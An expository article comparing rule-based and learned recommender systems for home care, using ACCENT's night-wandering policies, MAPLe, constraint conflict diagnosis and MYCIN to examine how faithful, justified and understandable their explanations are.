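# Rule-Based and Learned Recommenders in Health and Home Care: Explanation, Coverage and Adaptivity

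## Two ways to build a recommender for home care

A recommender is a system that selects or ranks actions, services or items for a particular person in a particular situation. Familiar examples suggest films or shoes. Home care is help with health and daily life that people receive where they live. A recommender for home care might suggest a glass of water, a visit from a nurse or a place in a nursing home.

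Families do much of this caring. Paid aides do much of the rest, helping with washing, dressing and meals, keeping house and watching for changes in health, often alone and with little supervision. For *We Are the Dirty Hands*, Green, Ruth and colleagues (2026) held workshops with 24 professional care workers about ambient-assisted living (AAL), the sensors, devices and software that support older or disabled people at home. Motion sensors, floor sensors, cameras and voice assistants run continuously. Software searches their signals for changes in how the resident moves or behaves, and a recommender turns the findings into advice for the resident or a carer. The home aides in the workshops expected the recommender to add to their work, because they would have to learn the system and then help the older person use it. Uptake among older people remains fairly low. *Adoption and Use of a Smart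 Home Connected Care System*, a study of a British telecommunications company's product, notes that only 54% of people over 75 in the United Kingdom regularly use the internet.

### From a suggestion to a decision

Suppose an 82-year-old woman with early dementia lives alone. At 1.15 in the morning she opens her front door, and a sensor on the frame detects it.

A recommender might respond with a suggestion to her, such as a voice in the hall that tells her the time and proposes going back to bed. She can ignore it. Or it might send an alert to a carer, perhaps her daughter, who loses some sleep and has to judge whether to drive over. If the door opens on many nights, the system might propose a care plan, with a late evening visit and a check on her sleeping tablets, for a care manager to accept, change or reject. Her night-time activity may also be one input to a calculation of how many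 hours of paid care she receives. If the calculation itself sets the number of hours, the output is a binding allocation of services.

The same programming technique can produce all of these outputs. They differ in who can override the system by replacing its output with their own decision, and in how much harm a mistake does. A silly suggestion at the door does very little harm, but a wrong allocation can leave her without help for months.

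Published systems fall at various points along this range. *DigiHEALTH*, a set of digital tools for healthy ageing, includes a recommender that sends older people personal messages about their well-being. Sun and Wang (2024), in *A Knowledge Graph–Based Dementia Care Intelligent Recommender System for Managing Dementia Care*, built a mobile system that proposes care plans to people caring for someone with dementia. *Digital Case Manager* describes recommenders that help families find care facilities and services to match a relative's medical condition, preferences and location. In Ontario, Hirdes, Poss and Curtin-Telegdi (2008), in *The Method for Assigning Priority Levels (MAPLe)*, sorted home care clients into five levels of urgency. MAPLe comes close to allocation, but its designers meant it to inform case managers, who make the decision. *An overview of clinical decision support systems*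 describes the same arrangement in traditional medical decision support, where software matches a patient's characteristics to a knowledge base and the clinician decides.

### Knowledge that people write down

A knowledge-based recommender makes its choices from explicitly stated knowledge. The most common kind is the rule-based recommender, which uses written if-then rules to determine the recommendation. Event-condition-action rules suit homes with sensors. Each rule specifies an action to take when an event occurs, if certain conditions hold. The home care system ACCENT uses these rules. For the woman at the door, a rule might alert her daughter when the front door opens, if the time is between 11 at night and 6 in the morning and no carer is in the house. The software compares each incoming event with its rules, checks the conditions against the facts it holds, and carries out the action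 of any rule that fits. *DigiHEALTH* adds an authoring tool that lets its operators write and revise rules for each setting.

Knowledge can also be stated as constraints. *Knowledge-based recommender systems* (Uta, Felfernig and colleagues, 2024) describes constraint-based recommenders, which select items from a catalogue. The designer lists variables *V*, each with a finite set of possible values, and constraints *C* that every acceptable item must satisfy. The user adds requirements *R*. The recommender discards items whose values contradict *C* or *R* and uses a ranking function to order the rest. In a catalogue of care services, the variables could be the hour of the visit, the aide's training and the weekly price. One constraint could bar aides without dementia training from visiting clients with dementia, and a client's daughter could add the requirement that the visit take place after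 nine in the evening.

Case-based recommenders compare a person's needs with described cases, attribute by attribute, and retrieve the closest matches instead of filtering. The designers choose the similarity measure used for the comparison. eHeaRSS, a healthcare system in the survey by Uta and colleagues, uses a person's health record and the records of similar cases to find suitable doctors.

### Knowledge that comes out of data

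A learned recommender makes its choices with a machine-learning model. Training adjusts the numbers inside the model, called parameters, until its outputs match recorded examples as closely as possible.

Collaborative filtering, the method familiar from online shops, finds people whose ratings or behaviour resemble the current user's and recommends what suited them. Content-based filtering, a related method, recommends items similar to those the user liked before. Neither is much use in home care at 1.15 in the morning, when no one is giving ratings.

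Classifiers are more useful there. A classifier takes measurements from sensors or care records and returns a category or a probability, such as a 70% chance that something is wrong. Other models learn a household's habits. *Routine-Deviation Detection in Smart-Home Sensor Networks Using GRU Prediction* applies a gated recurrent unit, a neural network for sequences, to smart-home sensor events. The network predicts the routine, and a large gap between the prediction and the actual events marks a deviation.

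*Recommender systems and reinforcement learning for human-building interaction and context-aware support* (2024) defines a reinforcement learning recommender as one that keeps adjusting to the user's reactions to maximise a reward, a numerical score for a good outcome. If the woman goes back to bed after a spoken message but not after a chime, the system will learn to use the spoken message more often.

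Language models, which produce text from patterns in large collections of writing, can also make recommendations. *Enhancing LLM-based Recommendation through Semantic-Aligned Collaborative Knowledge* (2025) distinguishes generative recommendation models, which build on a language model's ability to generate, from systems that phrase the recommendation task as text and have the model return a structured answer. A home care version might receive a written summary of the woman's week and a list of possible services, then name the service it rates highest.

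### Where the line runs, and a tree that sits on it

The two families differ in where their decision knowledge comes from. *The Application of Knowledge-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* makes this distinction between systems that reason from embedded rules and systems that learn from stored data or past experience. The form of the finished program does not determine which family it belongs to. A decision tree, for instance, is a chain of questions in which each answer leads to the next question and finally to an output. When developers turn a clinical protocol into such a tree, it is knowledge-based because every branch comes from a clinician's knowledge.

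MAPLe looks the same on paper but was built differently. Hirdes and colleagues started from 4,836 assessments of Ontario home care clients. They took candidate questions from the literature, existing eligibility systems and a panel of experts. A data-mining program then proposed the splits that made the clients within each branch most alike in outcome. The main outcome was whether the client, the family or a clinician thought the client would be better off living somewhere else.

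People then edited the tree. Based on the data, the first question in one candidate version was whether the client lived alone. A steering subcommittee rejected that question after long discussion, because families might hesitate to take in a frail relative if the relative could lose a nursing home place as a result. So the woman of 82 gains no priority from living alone.

MAPLe began as a learned recommender, though people pruned it heavily. The finished tree runs like a set of written rules, and anyone can trace a client's path through the questions. But a question is in the tree largely because it separated the clients in the sample well, and a client cannot tell from the path alone why that question should count.

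### What each kind needs at 1.15 in the morning

The rule for the woman's door needs a sensor, a clock, a way to tell whether a carer is in the house, and somebody to receive the alert. Above all, its author must have foreseen that she might open the door at night and decided which hours count. The rule needs no record of her past behaviour, so it works from the evening it is installed. It will also send an alert when she lets in the cat, unless the author wrote an exception for that.

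To recognise an unusual night, a learned model needs a history of door and motion events from her own home, or records from many other homes in which somebody has marked the nights that went wrong. Lacking such data is called the cold-start problem. Even with the data, the designers must choose how improbable an event has to be before the system reacts. If she has opened the door at 1.15 every night for a month, a model of her routine classifies another opening as normal, however dangerous the habit is.

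Once a system detects a deviation, it still needs a way to choose a recommendation, such as phoning the person's daughter. The simplest way is a written rule. Systems that combine written rules with learned models are called hybrid recommenders, and they are very common in the published literature.

### How common each technique is

Two reviews give usable counts. *Health Recommender Systems* (De Croon, Van Houdt and colleagues, 2021) covers 73 systems for laypeople but is now dated. *Why health recommender systems struggle to reach clinical practice* (El Miayar and Berrado, 2026) covers 136 journal articles from 2014 to 2025 and includes systems for clinicians.

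| Main technique | De Croon and colleagues, 73 systems | El Miayar and Berrado, 136 systems |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge-based | 16 (22%) | 20 (15%) |
| Machine learning or deep learning | no such category | 44 (32%) |
| Hybrid | 32 (44%) | 42 (31%) |
| Graph-based | no such category | 17 (13%) |
| Collaborative filtering | 3 (4%) | 7 (5%) |
| Content-based | 7 (10%) | 3 (2%) |
| Other, several compared, or not stated | 15 (21%) | 3 (2%) |

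The fall from 22% to 15% does not show that rules declined, because the reviews sampled different kinds of system and used different categories. The labels are also unreliable. De Croon and colleagues classified each system by its authors' description, so their knowledge-based group includes some that use reinforcement algorithms, among them one from a trial that sent exercise messages to 27 inactive people with type 2 diabetes. Their figure of 67% for systems that rely on knowledge-based techniques counts every hybrid as partly knowledge-based, even one that they describe as switching between content-based and collaborative filtering to recommend physiotherapy exercises.

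Other reviews use the term "knowledge-based" even more loosely. *Artificial Intelligence-Powered Recommender Systems for Promoting Healthy Habits and Active Aging* lists systems built with random forests and support vector machines, both standard machine-learning methods, under knowledge-based filtering. *Designing Clinical Decision Support Systems (CDSS)* treats machine learning as a type of knowledge-based design, so it counts every system it reviews as knowledge-based.

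Collaborative filtering is rare in health recommenders, although De Croon and colleagues call it the most used technique in recommenders generally. *Mapping Digital Nudges and Recommender Systems for Obesity Prevention*, a 2026 review, found it in only 2 of 68 articles, compared with 5 for knowledge-based approaches. Hybrids make up a large share in both broad reviews.

However, the counts provide little evidence about recommenders for homes with door sensors. Only 3 of the 136 systems in the newer review drew mainly on sensor data, and 11 produced alerts, compared with 89 that produced ranked lists. El Miayar and Berrado classed 120 of the systems as research prototypes and 5 as deployed. The percentages describe what researchers publish, which may differ greatly from what is used in people's homes.

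### The claim to test

A common view is that rule-based recommenders give better explanations than learned ones but have less coverage and adaptivity. Coverage here means the share of people, situations or possible recommendations for which a system can give a usable answer. Adaptivity is a system's ability to change its recommendations as a person, a household or medical knowledge changes.

The newer review offers some initial support on explanation. Knowledge-based and graph-based systems more often came with explanations built into their logic or tied to clinical evidence, while most articles on machine-learning systems reported none. But 81 of the 136 articles reported no explanation, and a system may have one that its article doesn't mention.

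Learned models can be more accurate than readable rules, as an older home care study shows. In *Using machine learning algorithms to guide rehabilitation planning for home care clients*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2007) compared an expert-written protocol with two learned models on data from 24,724 Ontario clients. All three used the same 19 assessment items to identify clients who would later improve in daily functioning or leave home care while staying in their own homes. Averaged over eight regions, the protocol missed 63% of those clients, while the learned models missed 42% and 39% and produced fewer false alarms. However, the learned models were harder to read. One of them, a support vector machine, kept about three quarters of its training cases as reference points, so there is no short rule to show a client. Zhu and colleagues used the models' results to suggest changes to the written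 protocol.

A 2016 review, summarised by De Croon and colleagues, already warned that knowledge-based techniques might limit how relevant a system is to the individual and how well it can adapt in real time.

Coverage is the least settled part of the claim. *Biodiagnostics in an era of global pandemics* gives the familiar argument that written knowledge stays limited in scale because experts' time is expensive and some fields lack the evidence needed to write rules. But it also observes that learned systems often handle a single disease, while knowledge-based systems diagnose many.

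## How a rule-based home care system decides and answers why

The home care system ACCENT shows what written rules contribute to explanation, because its developers had to add an explanation tool to it. Kenneth Turner and colleagues at the University of Stirling first built ACCENT to control internet telephone calls and later adapted it to home care. In *Explaining The Operation of A Home Care System*, Turner (2015) reports that people without technical training found it hard to predict what the system would do, or to understand why it had or had not done something, even though they could read the rules in slightly stilted English. They also needed a record of when the rules had run and a way to query it.

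### From trigger to action

Turner calls ACCENT's event-condition-action rules "policies" and the event that starts a policy its "trigger". ACCENT comes with more than a hundred policy templates. A carer usually picks one and fills in a detail such as a bedtime or an emergency phone number, and can edit the policy later.

One of Turner's example policies, "Discourage night wandering", fits the 82-year-old woman at her front door. In Turner's example, a porch door opens at 1.15 in the morning.

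When her door opens, the sensor sends a signal to a small computer in the house. Some signals then pass through a filter. *Flexible Management of Smart Homes* (Turner, 2011) gives the logic for a fall detector, in which the software waits 30 seconds after the first signal, then checks for movement, and raises a fall alert only if another 30 seconds pass without any. A door signal needs no filter and can become a trigger immediately.

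The policy server, the program that runs the rules, now retrieves the policies that apply to the woman and keeps those with a matching trigger, which rules out a policy that responds to temperature readings. It then checks conditions such as the time of day. *Policy Conflicts in Home Care Systems* (Wang and Turner, 2008) includes an earlier night-wandering rule that applied from 10 at night to 7 in the morning, so 1.15 would meet its time condition. That rule reacted to movement in the bedroom, so it would presumably have told her to go back to bed whenever she got up to use the toilet.

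The remaining policies are either regular policies, which apply whatever the household's goals are, or goal-related policies, which run only if they help meet goals someone has set, such as comfort or low energy use. "Discourage night wandering" is a regular policy, so changing the goals cannot switch it off. The server combines it with any goal-related policies it has selected, extracts the actions and checks them for conflicts. At 1.15 the server produces three actions. It plays a voice reminder telling her to go back to bed, and turns on the lounge and kitchen lights to draw her back into the house. Turner and Campbell (2009), in *Goals for Telecare Networks*, timed the whole procedure at about two seconds.

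### Choosing between comfort and energy

The server scores each goal and selects the set of goal-related policies with the best total, so it can accept partial success on a goal. To allow this scoring, each goal-related policy includes an estimate of its effects. In one of Turner's examples, a policy turns a heater to high when the house is cold, which is estimated to add 5°C and use 3 kWh of energy.

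Suppose the room is at 16°C, the woman's ideal is 21°C, and the household has two goals, comfort and saving energy. The following scaling is invented to keep the numbers small:

score = −(comfort weight) × (degrees from ideal ÷ 5) − (energy weight) × (kWh used ÷ 3)

The higher score wins.

| Weights | Leave the heater off | Turn the heater on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort 2, energy 1 | −2 × 1 − 1 × 0 = −2 | −2 × 0 − 1 × 1 = −1 | Heater on |
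| Comfort 1, energy 2 | −1 × 1 − 2 × 0 = −1 | −1 × 0 − 2 × 1 = −2 | Heater off |

Both rows have the same room, heater and policy. Under the lower row's weights, if the woman's daughter asks why the heating is off, the true answer is that heating was "not optimal for the goals".

The weights also determine the temperature below which the heater comes on. With comfort at 2 and energy at 1, the two options tie at 17.25°C, where heating would overshoot the ideal by 1.25°C. In a warmer room the heater stays off. Turner and Campbell's example has eight goals, set by people including a doctor, a warden and a relative. In that example, the system rejected the heating policy at 17°C and would have chosen it at 16°C or below.

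The invented example is more sensitive to goal weights than the real system. Swapping weights of 2 and 1 changes the outcome in the example, whereas Turner and Campbell found that the real system's outcome usually stayed the same even when weights varied over a ratio of 10 to 1. *The ACCENT Policy Wizard* (Turner and Campbell, 2014) describes sliders that set each goal's weight between 0.1 and 10. A carer who moves the comfort slider up to get a warmer room may well see no change.

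"Not optimal for the goals" also gives the user rather little information. Turner imagines a user who gets this answer about a policy that cools the house with air conditioning. The user might work out that comfort ranks too low relative to energy, and raise it, but has to make that inference without help.

The choice also depends on the 5°C estimate. Turner noted in 2011 that such estimates take expert judgement, which is why they come ready-made in the library. If this heater adds only 2°C, turning it on should score −2.2 with the weights at 2 and 1, so the heater should have stayed off. An explanation that cites the 5°C estimate would still correctly describe how the software chose, even though the choice was a poor one.

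### When two actions clash

The selected policies can contradict each other. Turner gives the example of a policy that keeps the downstairs lights off at night to save energy. That policy would forbid the lounge light at 1.15. ACCENT settles such conflicts with further written rules, which Turner calls resolution policies. The actions that other policies propose trigger these rules. One rule follows the policy with the stronger preference when two policies send different settings to the same device. If the carer marked the night-wandering policy "must" and the energy policy "should", the lounge light goes on. Other rules follow the newer policy, or the one that covers a whole group of houses, or leave the decision to the householder.

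Someone has to foresee each kind of clash and recognise apparent clashes that are harmless. For example, if two text messages are due to go to the same person, the system should normally send both, even though they look like two settings for one device. One might be about the house being too cold and the other about a favourite programme that is about to start.

Wang and Turner describe conflicts that they consider specific to home care. A social work department and a clinic may both write policies for the same house, and neither outranks the other. A fire may break out while the system is still repeating a reminder about tablets. If someone breaks down the front door, one policy may remind the resident to close it while another advises her to stay in her room and call for help. Unless the policy author has linked the two situations, the software finds no conflict and plays both messages.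 The system could accurately explain that each message came from a policy whose trigger had occurred, but this would be of little use to her.

### Three kinds of question

The server keeps a history of how it processed each trigger. This history serves as a rule trace, a record of which rules fired on which facts to produce a recommendation. Users query it through a web form.

Users can pick a policy and ask when it ran. In Turner's example, the trigger for the policy "Avoid cold house" had occurred three times, but once the policy did not run because its conditions did not hold. The software gets this from the stored activations, which show how far the policy progressed each time. For a goal-related policy, it also reports whether the policy was optimal.

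Users can ask what would happen if something occurred. They describe a trigger, such as the porch door opening, and add a time. The server runs this imagined trigger through the current policies as if it were real and lists the actions that would result. Turner's three night-wandering actions come from a question of this kind, which doesn't require an earlier night in the history. *The ACCENT Policy System for Home Care* (Turner, 2017) lists a setting that makes the server record these simulated activations too, so that the question tool can use them.

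They can also ask why an action did or did not happen. The software looks for the action in the history and names the policy behind it, along with any later action on the same device. In Turner's example, the policy "Avoid cold house" had set the heating to warm and then, when the house was colder, to hot, so an answer that covered only the first action would have been true but misleading.

To ask why something did not happen, the user selects "not" in front of the action. The cause can lie at any stage, and each stage needs a different remedy. The table gives invented answers to why a lounge light stayed off when the woman opened her door.

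| Stage | True answer to "why is the lounge light not on?" | What a carer could change |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | No policy responds to this door | Add a policy |
| Condition | The policy applies only after 2 a.m. | The hours |
| Goals | The policy was not optimal for the goals | The goal weights |
| Conflict | A stronger policy keeps downstairs lights off at night | The preference of either policy |
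| Later action | The light went on, and another policy turned it off | The other policy |

The tool does not always identify the stage in one step. If nothing has happened to the light, the tool may report only that no action for this device has occurred. The daughter then has to check the policy's history or simulate the door opening to find out more.

Answers about the future can also be incomplete. Turner and Campbell note in their manual that the tool shows only what the server can compute immediately and leaves out anything triggered when a timer runs out. Suppose a policy plays the reminder, waits ten minutes for the woman to come back in, and then phones her daughter. The simulated answer would include the reminder but not the phone call.

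The system can explain a past action only while the record of it is still in the history. Turner's 2017 report gives a default limit of 128 records, and in 2011 Turner put the rate of triggers at a few per minute. If every trigger leaves a record and two arrive each minute, the history covers about an hour, so a daughter who asks at breakfast what happened at 1.15 could be too late. An installer can raise the limit. Turner saw little point in asking about actions more than a day or so old, but a care manager reviewing a month of disturbed nights would probably want to.

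ACCENT's traces are short because its policies do not build on one another's conclusions. Expert systems such as MYCIN, a 1970s program that advised doctors on infections, chain many rules together, and a bare list of those rules explains much less.

A trace records what happened, but the reader has to work out a remedy. A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have produced the desired outcome. In the cold room, it might be that the heater would have come on if comfort had been weighted above energy. *From Facts to Foils* (Trapp and Sadeghi, 2025) presents what it describes as the first generator of such explanations for rule-based smart environments, and compares them with causal explanations in a study of 17 people. Participants preferred causal explanations for their simpler language and when time was short, and counterfactual ones when they wanted to fix a problem.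 A carer woken at 1.15 may therefore need a causal explanation, while a carer adjusting the policies the next day may need a counterfactual one.

### Five carers and nine questions

Turner tested the question tool on five carers who had never used ACCENT. The five women, aged 21 to 63, were a telecare manager, a care home manager, two care home assistants and a care developer. Only the care developer knew much about computing. Turner hypothesized that after 45 minutes of training, someone with a care background and basic computing knowledge could use the tool to answer nine questions about the system with 80% accuracy in at most 25 minutes.

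Each carer had a one-to-one introduction and then worked alone. Turner had already run triggers through the system, so it had a history the carers did not know. They had to find out, for example, what would happen if the front door opened at 1 a.m., why the bedside light was on, and why a lamp in the lounge was not off. To do this, they translated each question into settings on the form and then interpreted the result.

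| | Expected | Average | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 45 minutes | 31 minutes | 24 to 39 |
| Answering the nine questions | 25 minutes | 14 minutes | 7 to 25 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 95% | 94% to 97% |

The carers also rated five statements about the tool, such as whether it was straightforward to use and whether they would use it themselves. Each statement averaged 4.4 or 4.6 out of 5. The carers complained mostly about wording. "Goal" and "policy" already have specific meanings in care work. "Value" could mean a temperature or a time of day, and "set" could mean adjusting an appliance or storing a fact. Two carers found it awkward to put "not" in front of an action.

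All five did better than the hypothesis required, except that the slowest just met the time limit. Turner acknowledges that five people are too few for statistically meaningful conclusions. They were not a random sample of care workers, but even in a random sample, all five would pass about one time in twenty if only 55% of care workers could pass.

A test with only five people is mainly useful for finding serious faults. A problem that stops half of all beginners would have a 97% chance of affecting at least one of the five, and no such problem appeared. Many care workers can therefore probably learn to use the form with about half an hour of one-to-one teaching.

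The test does not show how much the tool helped. Turner recruited the carers and marked their answers, and no comparison group answered the same questions by reading the policies alone. The test also did not examine whether carers who understand the system then set better policies.

ACCENT had run for three years in two homes, with the question tool in use for the last nine months, but the homes belonged to volunteers whom Turner describes as ordinary householders. No vulnerable residents took part. The woman with dementia would hear a voice in her hall at night, but the explanation for it would be on a web page designed for someone else. Turner suggested adding spoken questions and answers, mainly for people with sensory impairments, and was talking to a local authority about a trial in real users' homes.

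### When nothing in the catalogue fits

ACCENT trades one goal against another and chooses the best total. A constraint-based recommender accepts only items that meet every requirement, so it sometimes finds none, and the user then wants to know why the list is empty.

The solution set contains every item whose values for the variables *V* satisfy both the designer's constraints *C* and the user's requirements *R*. If it is empty, some requirements must be incompatible under the constraints. Uta and colleagues define a conflict set as a subset of *R* that is inconsistent with *C*. A conflict set is minimal if no smaller subset of it is also a conflict set, so dropping any one of its requirements resolves the conflict.

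Take an invented catalogue of evening visits for the woman of 82.

| Service | Time of visit | Aide trained in dementia care | Price per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 p.m. | Yes | £180 |
| B | 10 p.m. | No | £150 |
| C | 10 p.m. | Yes | £260 |

The provider's one constraint is that a client with dementia must have an aide trained in dementia care. The daughter requires a visit after 9 p.m., a price of at most £200 and a female aide. All three services can offer a female aide, but Service A is too early, B does not meet the provider's constraint, and C costs too much.

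The minimal conflict contains only the late visit and the price limit, so the daughter will have a service to choose from if she drops either one. Telling her that her three requirements are incompatible would be true, but she might then give up the female aide, which would not resolve the conflict.

Even this explanation leaves out the provider's constraint. By definition, a conflict set contains only the user's requirements, because the method treats the constraints as fixed. Without the provider's constraint, service B would meet all three of the daughter's requirements. If the software reports only that a late visit and a £200 limit are incompatible, the difficulty seems to come entirely from her wishes. The provider's constraint is explicit in the software, so a designer could have the software display it as well. The daughter can question whether the constraint is sensible only if she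 knows that it exists.

A user whose requirements conflict in several ways needs to know which ones to give up. In this literature, a diagnosis is a set of requirements whose removal leaves the rest satisfiable. *An Efficient Diagnosis Algorithm for Inconsistent Constraint Sets* (Felfernig, Schubert and Zehentner, 2021) gives the example of a buyer who wants an estate car with four-wheel drive that uses 4 litres of fuel per 100 kilometres. Under the example's constraints, any two of these requirements conflict, so the buyer can keep only one. This gives three minimal diagnoses, each with two requirements to drop.

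The usual method finds the minimal conflicts and then works out which removals would resolve them all. This can be too slow for someone waiting at a screen. Felfernig and colleagues' algorithm, FastDiag, searches for a diagnosis directly and tries to preserve the requirements that matter most to the user. Suppose four-wheel drive matters most to the buyer and the body type least. FastDiag drops the body type and finds that the other two requirements still conflict. It then drops the fuel limit too, which resolves the conflict, and checks whether dropping the fuel limit alone would have been enough. It would not, so the diagnosis is to drop both and keep the four-wheel drive.

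*WeeVis*, a recommendation environment that uses the same algorithm, can propose changing a requirement instead of deleting it. *An Overview of Direct Diagnosis and Repair Techniques* (2021) describes the aim as suggesting changes that the user is likely to accept. For example, WeeVis might suggest that the daughter raise the price limit to £260 instead of dropping it.

### Planning a smart home with Casa Vecchia

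The Casa Vecchia project in Austria used constraints to choose the equipment for a home. Over four years, its researchers installed smart home technology for older people in about 20 households in rural Carinthia and observed how they used it. Each installation took home visits and many planning meetings. In *Recommending and Configuring Smart Home Installations*, Leitner, Fercher and colleagues describe a planner they built to automate this work and reach more homes. They ruled out collaborative and content-based filtering because people install smart home equipment too rarely to produce enough ratings to learn from.

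The planner begins with questions about the user's main interests, the building and the scale of the work. The user then draws a floor plan and places existing devices and furniture in the rooms. Written rules turn this information into a list of components. For instance, if the user wants security and has an electric stove, the rules add a stove sensor, a device to control the stove and a kitchen smoke detector. The woman's daughter would not need to know beforehand that stove sensors exist. The rule also provides a reason for each item.

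Some answers call for incompatible equipment. Avoiding "electric smog", meaning emissions from wireless devices, requires a wired system, while keeping the price low requires a wireless one, so a user who wants both has a minimal conflict of two requirements. The planner flags the conflict but lets the user continue, since later answers may resolve it. If the conflict remains at the end, the planner explains it, and the user can accept either more emissions or a higher cost.

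Other conflicts allow a compromise. Remote control requires the system to run day and night, which works against saving energy, but the user could leave only certain components running, such as the heating.

Remote support conflicts with privacy because data must leave the house. Leitner and colleagues suggest stressing that the data are encrypted and that only a predefined group of people can see them. This may well reassure the user, but if she required that no data leave the house, she still has to relax that requirement. An explanation that only reassured her would hide that choice.

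In tests of an earlier prototype, people found it easier to place their devices on a floor plan than to answer written questions about the number and position of those devices. Leitner and colleagues left a detailed evaluation of the new planner to future work.

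## What a good explanation must do: be faithful, give grounds, be understood

When the daughter asks why a voice told her mother to go back to bed, the answer can succeed or fail in three separate ways. It is faithful if it states what actually determined the output, in this case the door opening and the hours in the policy. It justifies the output if it gives medical, practical or moral grounds for thinking the output right. The daughter understands it if she can use it, for example to predict what the system will do tomorrow night.

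A sentence can pass one of these tests and fail another, as some invented answers show.

| Answer to "why did the voice play?" | Faithful? | Gives grounds? | Understood by the daughter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The front door opened at 1.15, and the reminder applies from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m." | Yes | No | Yes |
| "Trigger 4471 matched policy 12, conditions true, 3 actions returned." | Yes | No | No |
| "People with dementia who go out at night can get lost or dangerously cold." | No | Yes | Yes |
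| "The system noticed that your mother was confused." | No | Only if it is true | Yes |

The answer about getting lost may well be why somebody wrote the policy. But the software doesn't contain that reason, and it would have played the reminder even if walking the streets at night were safe. The answer about confusion is the most dangerous of the four, because it is easy to understand and no sensor in the house measures confusion. A daughter who believed it might stop watching for confusion herself.

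The usual case for rules in care runs the three tests together:

1. The rule trace is the computation itself.
2. A carer can read it.
3. So the carer learns the real reason for the recommendation.

### Is the trace the computation?

An explanation of the rules is faithful if the software generates it from the rules themselves. The alternative is "canned text", which a programmer writes in advance and attaches to each part of the program. In *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, William Swartout, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, pointed out that programmers can change the code and the canned text independently, so nothing guarantees that they still agree. If a carer moves the start of the night-wandering policy from 10 p.m. to midnight, a canned message may still give the old hours, whereas an explanation generated from the current rule will give the new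 ones.

However, a trace shows only how the rules used the facts they received. "The front door opened at 1.15" means that a sensor reported an opening, which a loose magnet could also cause. The fall that triggers an ACCENT policy is already an inference. *Explainable and Trustworthy AI in Long-Term Care*, by Kampel, Gallistl and von Laufenberg, describes ceiling-mounted depth sensors that follow residents' posture and movement and raise an alert when they detect a predefined fall pattern. An explanation that cites the pattern is accurate but incomplete, because a nurse who finds the resident sitting calmly on the floor with a jigsaw needs to know how the software inferred the posture.

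The gap widens when a learned model supplies the fact. Suppose a rule proposes a late evening visit whenever a resident's fall-risk score exceeds 0.7, and the woman's score is 0.74. The trace correctly records the score, the threshold and the action, but what produced the score lies in the model's parameters. If the score rose mainly because she now visits the kitchen less often, her daughter could not learn this from the trace. The rule is readable, but the most important reason for the recommendation may still be hidden. Explaining the score would take a post-hoc method, a separate step that constructs an explanation after the model has produced its output.

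Numbers can mislead even when experts write them by hand. MYCIN, the infection adviser built at Stanford, attached a "certainty factor" to each conclusion. For patients with bacterial meningitis who are taking corticosteroids, when the only evidence is circumstantial, one rule gives *E. coli* a factor of 0.4 as the cause and another bacterium, *Klebsiella*, 0.2. William Clancey, who worked on MYCIN, explains in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of a 1983 article, that the factors in such rules generally combine how strongly the evidence points to a cause with how important it is to consider that cause when choosing treatment. A doctor who read 0.4 as a probability would misunderstand the trace even if it faithfully showed MYCIN's reasoning.

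### Can a carer read it?

MYCIN's explanations grew out of a debugging command. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, Edward Shortliffe had added the command to display the current rule in the programming language LISP. The team then realised that showing a physician the same rule in English would partly justify the program's question, so they built a translator.

An explanation made by translating a program's steps into English can still include details that matter only to programmers. Swartout's example is the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, which recommended doses of digitalis, a heart drug whose helpful dose is close to its poisonous one. When a user asked how the program had checked for myxedema, a thyroid disease, it listed its steps. Several of these were adding myxedema to one internal list or removing it from another. The program needed those steps to keep track of why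 it was lowering the dose, but Swartout thought they were more likely to confuse a physician than to help. The one thing a physician would want to know, that the dose was going down, appeared only as a "factor of reduction" of 0.67.

Nunes and Jannach (2020), in *A Systematic Review and Taxonomy of Explanations in Decision Support*, cover 217 studies and describe the same difficulty with early expert systems. Those systems' explanations were often just the chain of rules applied, which non-experts found hard to understand, so often only developers used them. Turner also considered a bare trace more useful for debugging than for explaining, although ACCENT's carers managed well with a form that let them query a trace.

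The number of explanations is another obstacle. *Automatically Explaining Machine Learning Prediction Results* (2018) reports a method that searches for rules to explain a learned model's predictions of type 2 diabetes. It found explanations for 87.4% of the patients whom the model had correctly predicted would be diagnosed within a year. It produced an average of 41.7 explanations for each of these patients, one per rule, of which 29.8 pointed to something a person could act on. Many of the rules were redundant. The rules are post-hoc and don't trace how the model made its predictions, but a rule-based recommender with 42 applicable rules would give its reader just as much to read. A carer who spent 20 seconds on each rule would need about 14 minutes per patient.

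Besides going unread, a long explanation may lead people to rely too heavily on the system. *Evaluating XAI* (van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues, 2021) summarises a study in which explanations with too many rule factors had this effect, while explanations with too few led people to rely on themselves.

Designers can shorten a trace by leaving things out. Swartout (1983), in *XPLAIN*, describes a successor to the digitalis program that hides steps marked as interesting only to programmers when it explains itself to physicians. The shorter account is still true. But Swartout also considered "white lies", the simplifications that teachers use. An older version of the digitalis program cut the dose by a fixed percentage once a patient's potassium fell below a threshold, while a newer one reduced it on a sliding scale that depended on how low the potassium was. Since the threshold is easier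 to grasp, a program could present it first and correct it afterwards, though XPLAIN did not. A user who missed the correction would expect the wrong dose, so even a rule-based system can make its explanations easier to understand by making them less faithful.

Short explanations can also fail because of their vocabulary. In the spring of 1979, Swartout ran informal trials in which medical students and fellows used the digitalis program and asked questions aloud. Some asked how it calculated things or why a recommendation made sense. Others did not understand the program's questions. One had to say whether a patient's renal function was "stable" when the kidneys were working abnormally but no worse than before. A home care system that asks whether the woman "sleeps normally" would cause the same confusion if she has woken at one o'clock every night for thirty years. XPLAIN did not address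 such misunderstandings.

### Does the carer learn the real reason?

If the trace is complete, short and in plain words, the carer knows what caused the recommendation. But MYCIN shows that such a trace may reveal little about whether the recommendation is right.

One of MYCIN's rules bars the antibiotic tetracycline for patients under 8 years old. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), Clancey recalls writing an essay about this rule in April 1975 because he understood all the words but could not see why the rule was correct. The rule exists because the drug binds into growing bones and teeth and permanently blackens the teeth. MYCIN did not contain this information, so it could report that it had ruled out tetracycline because the patient was 5, but could not explain why the patient's age mattered.

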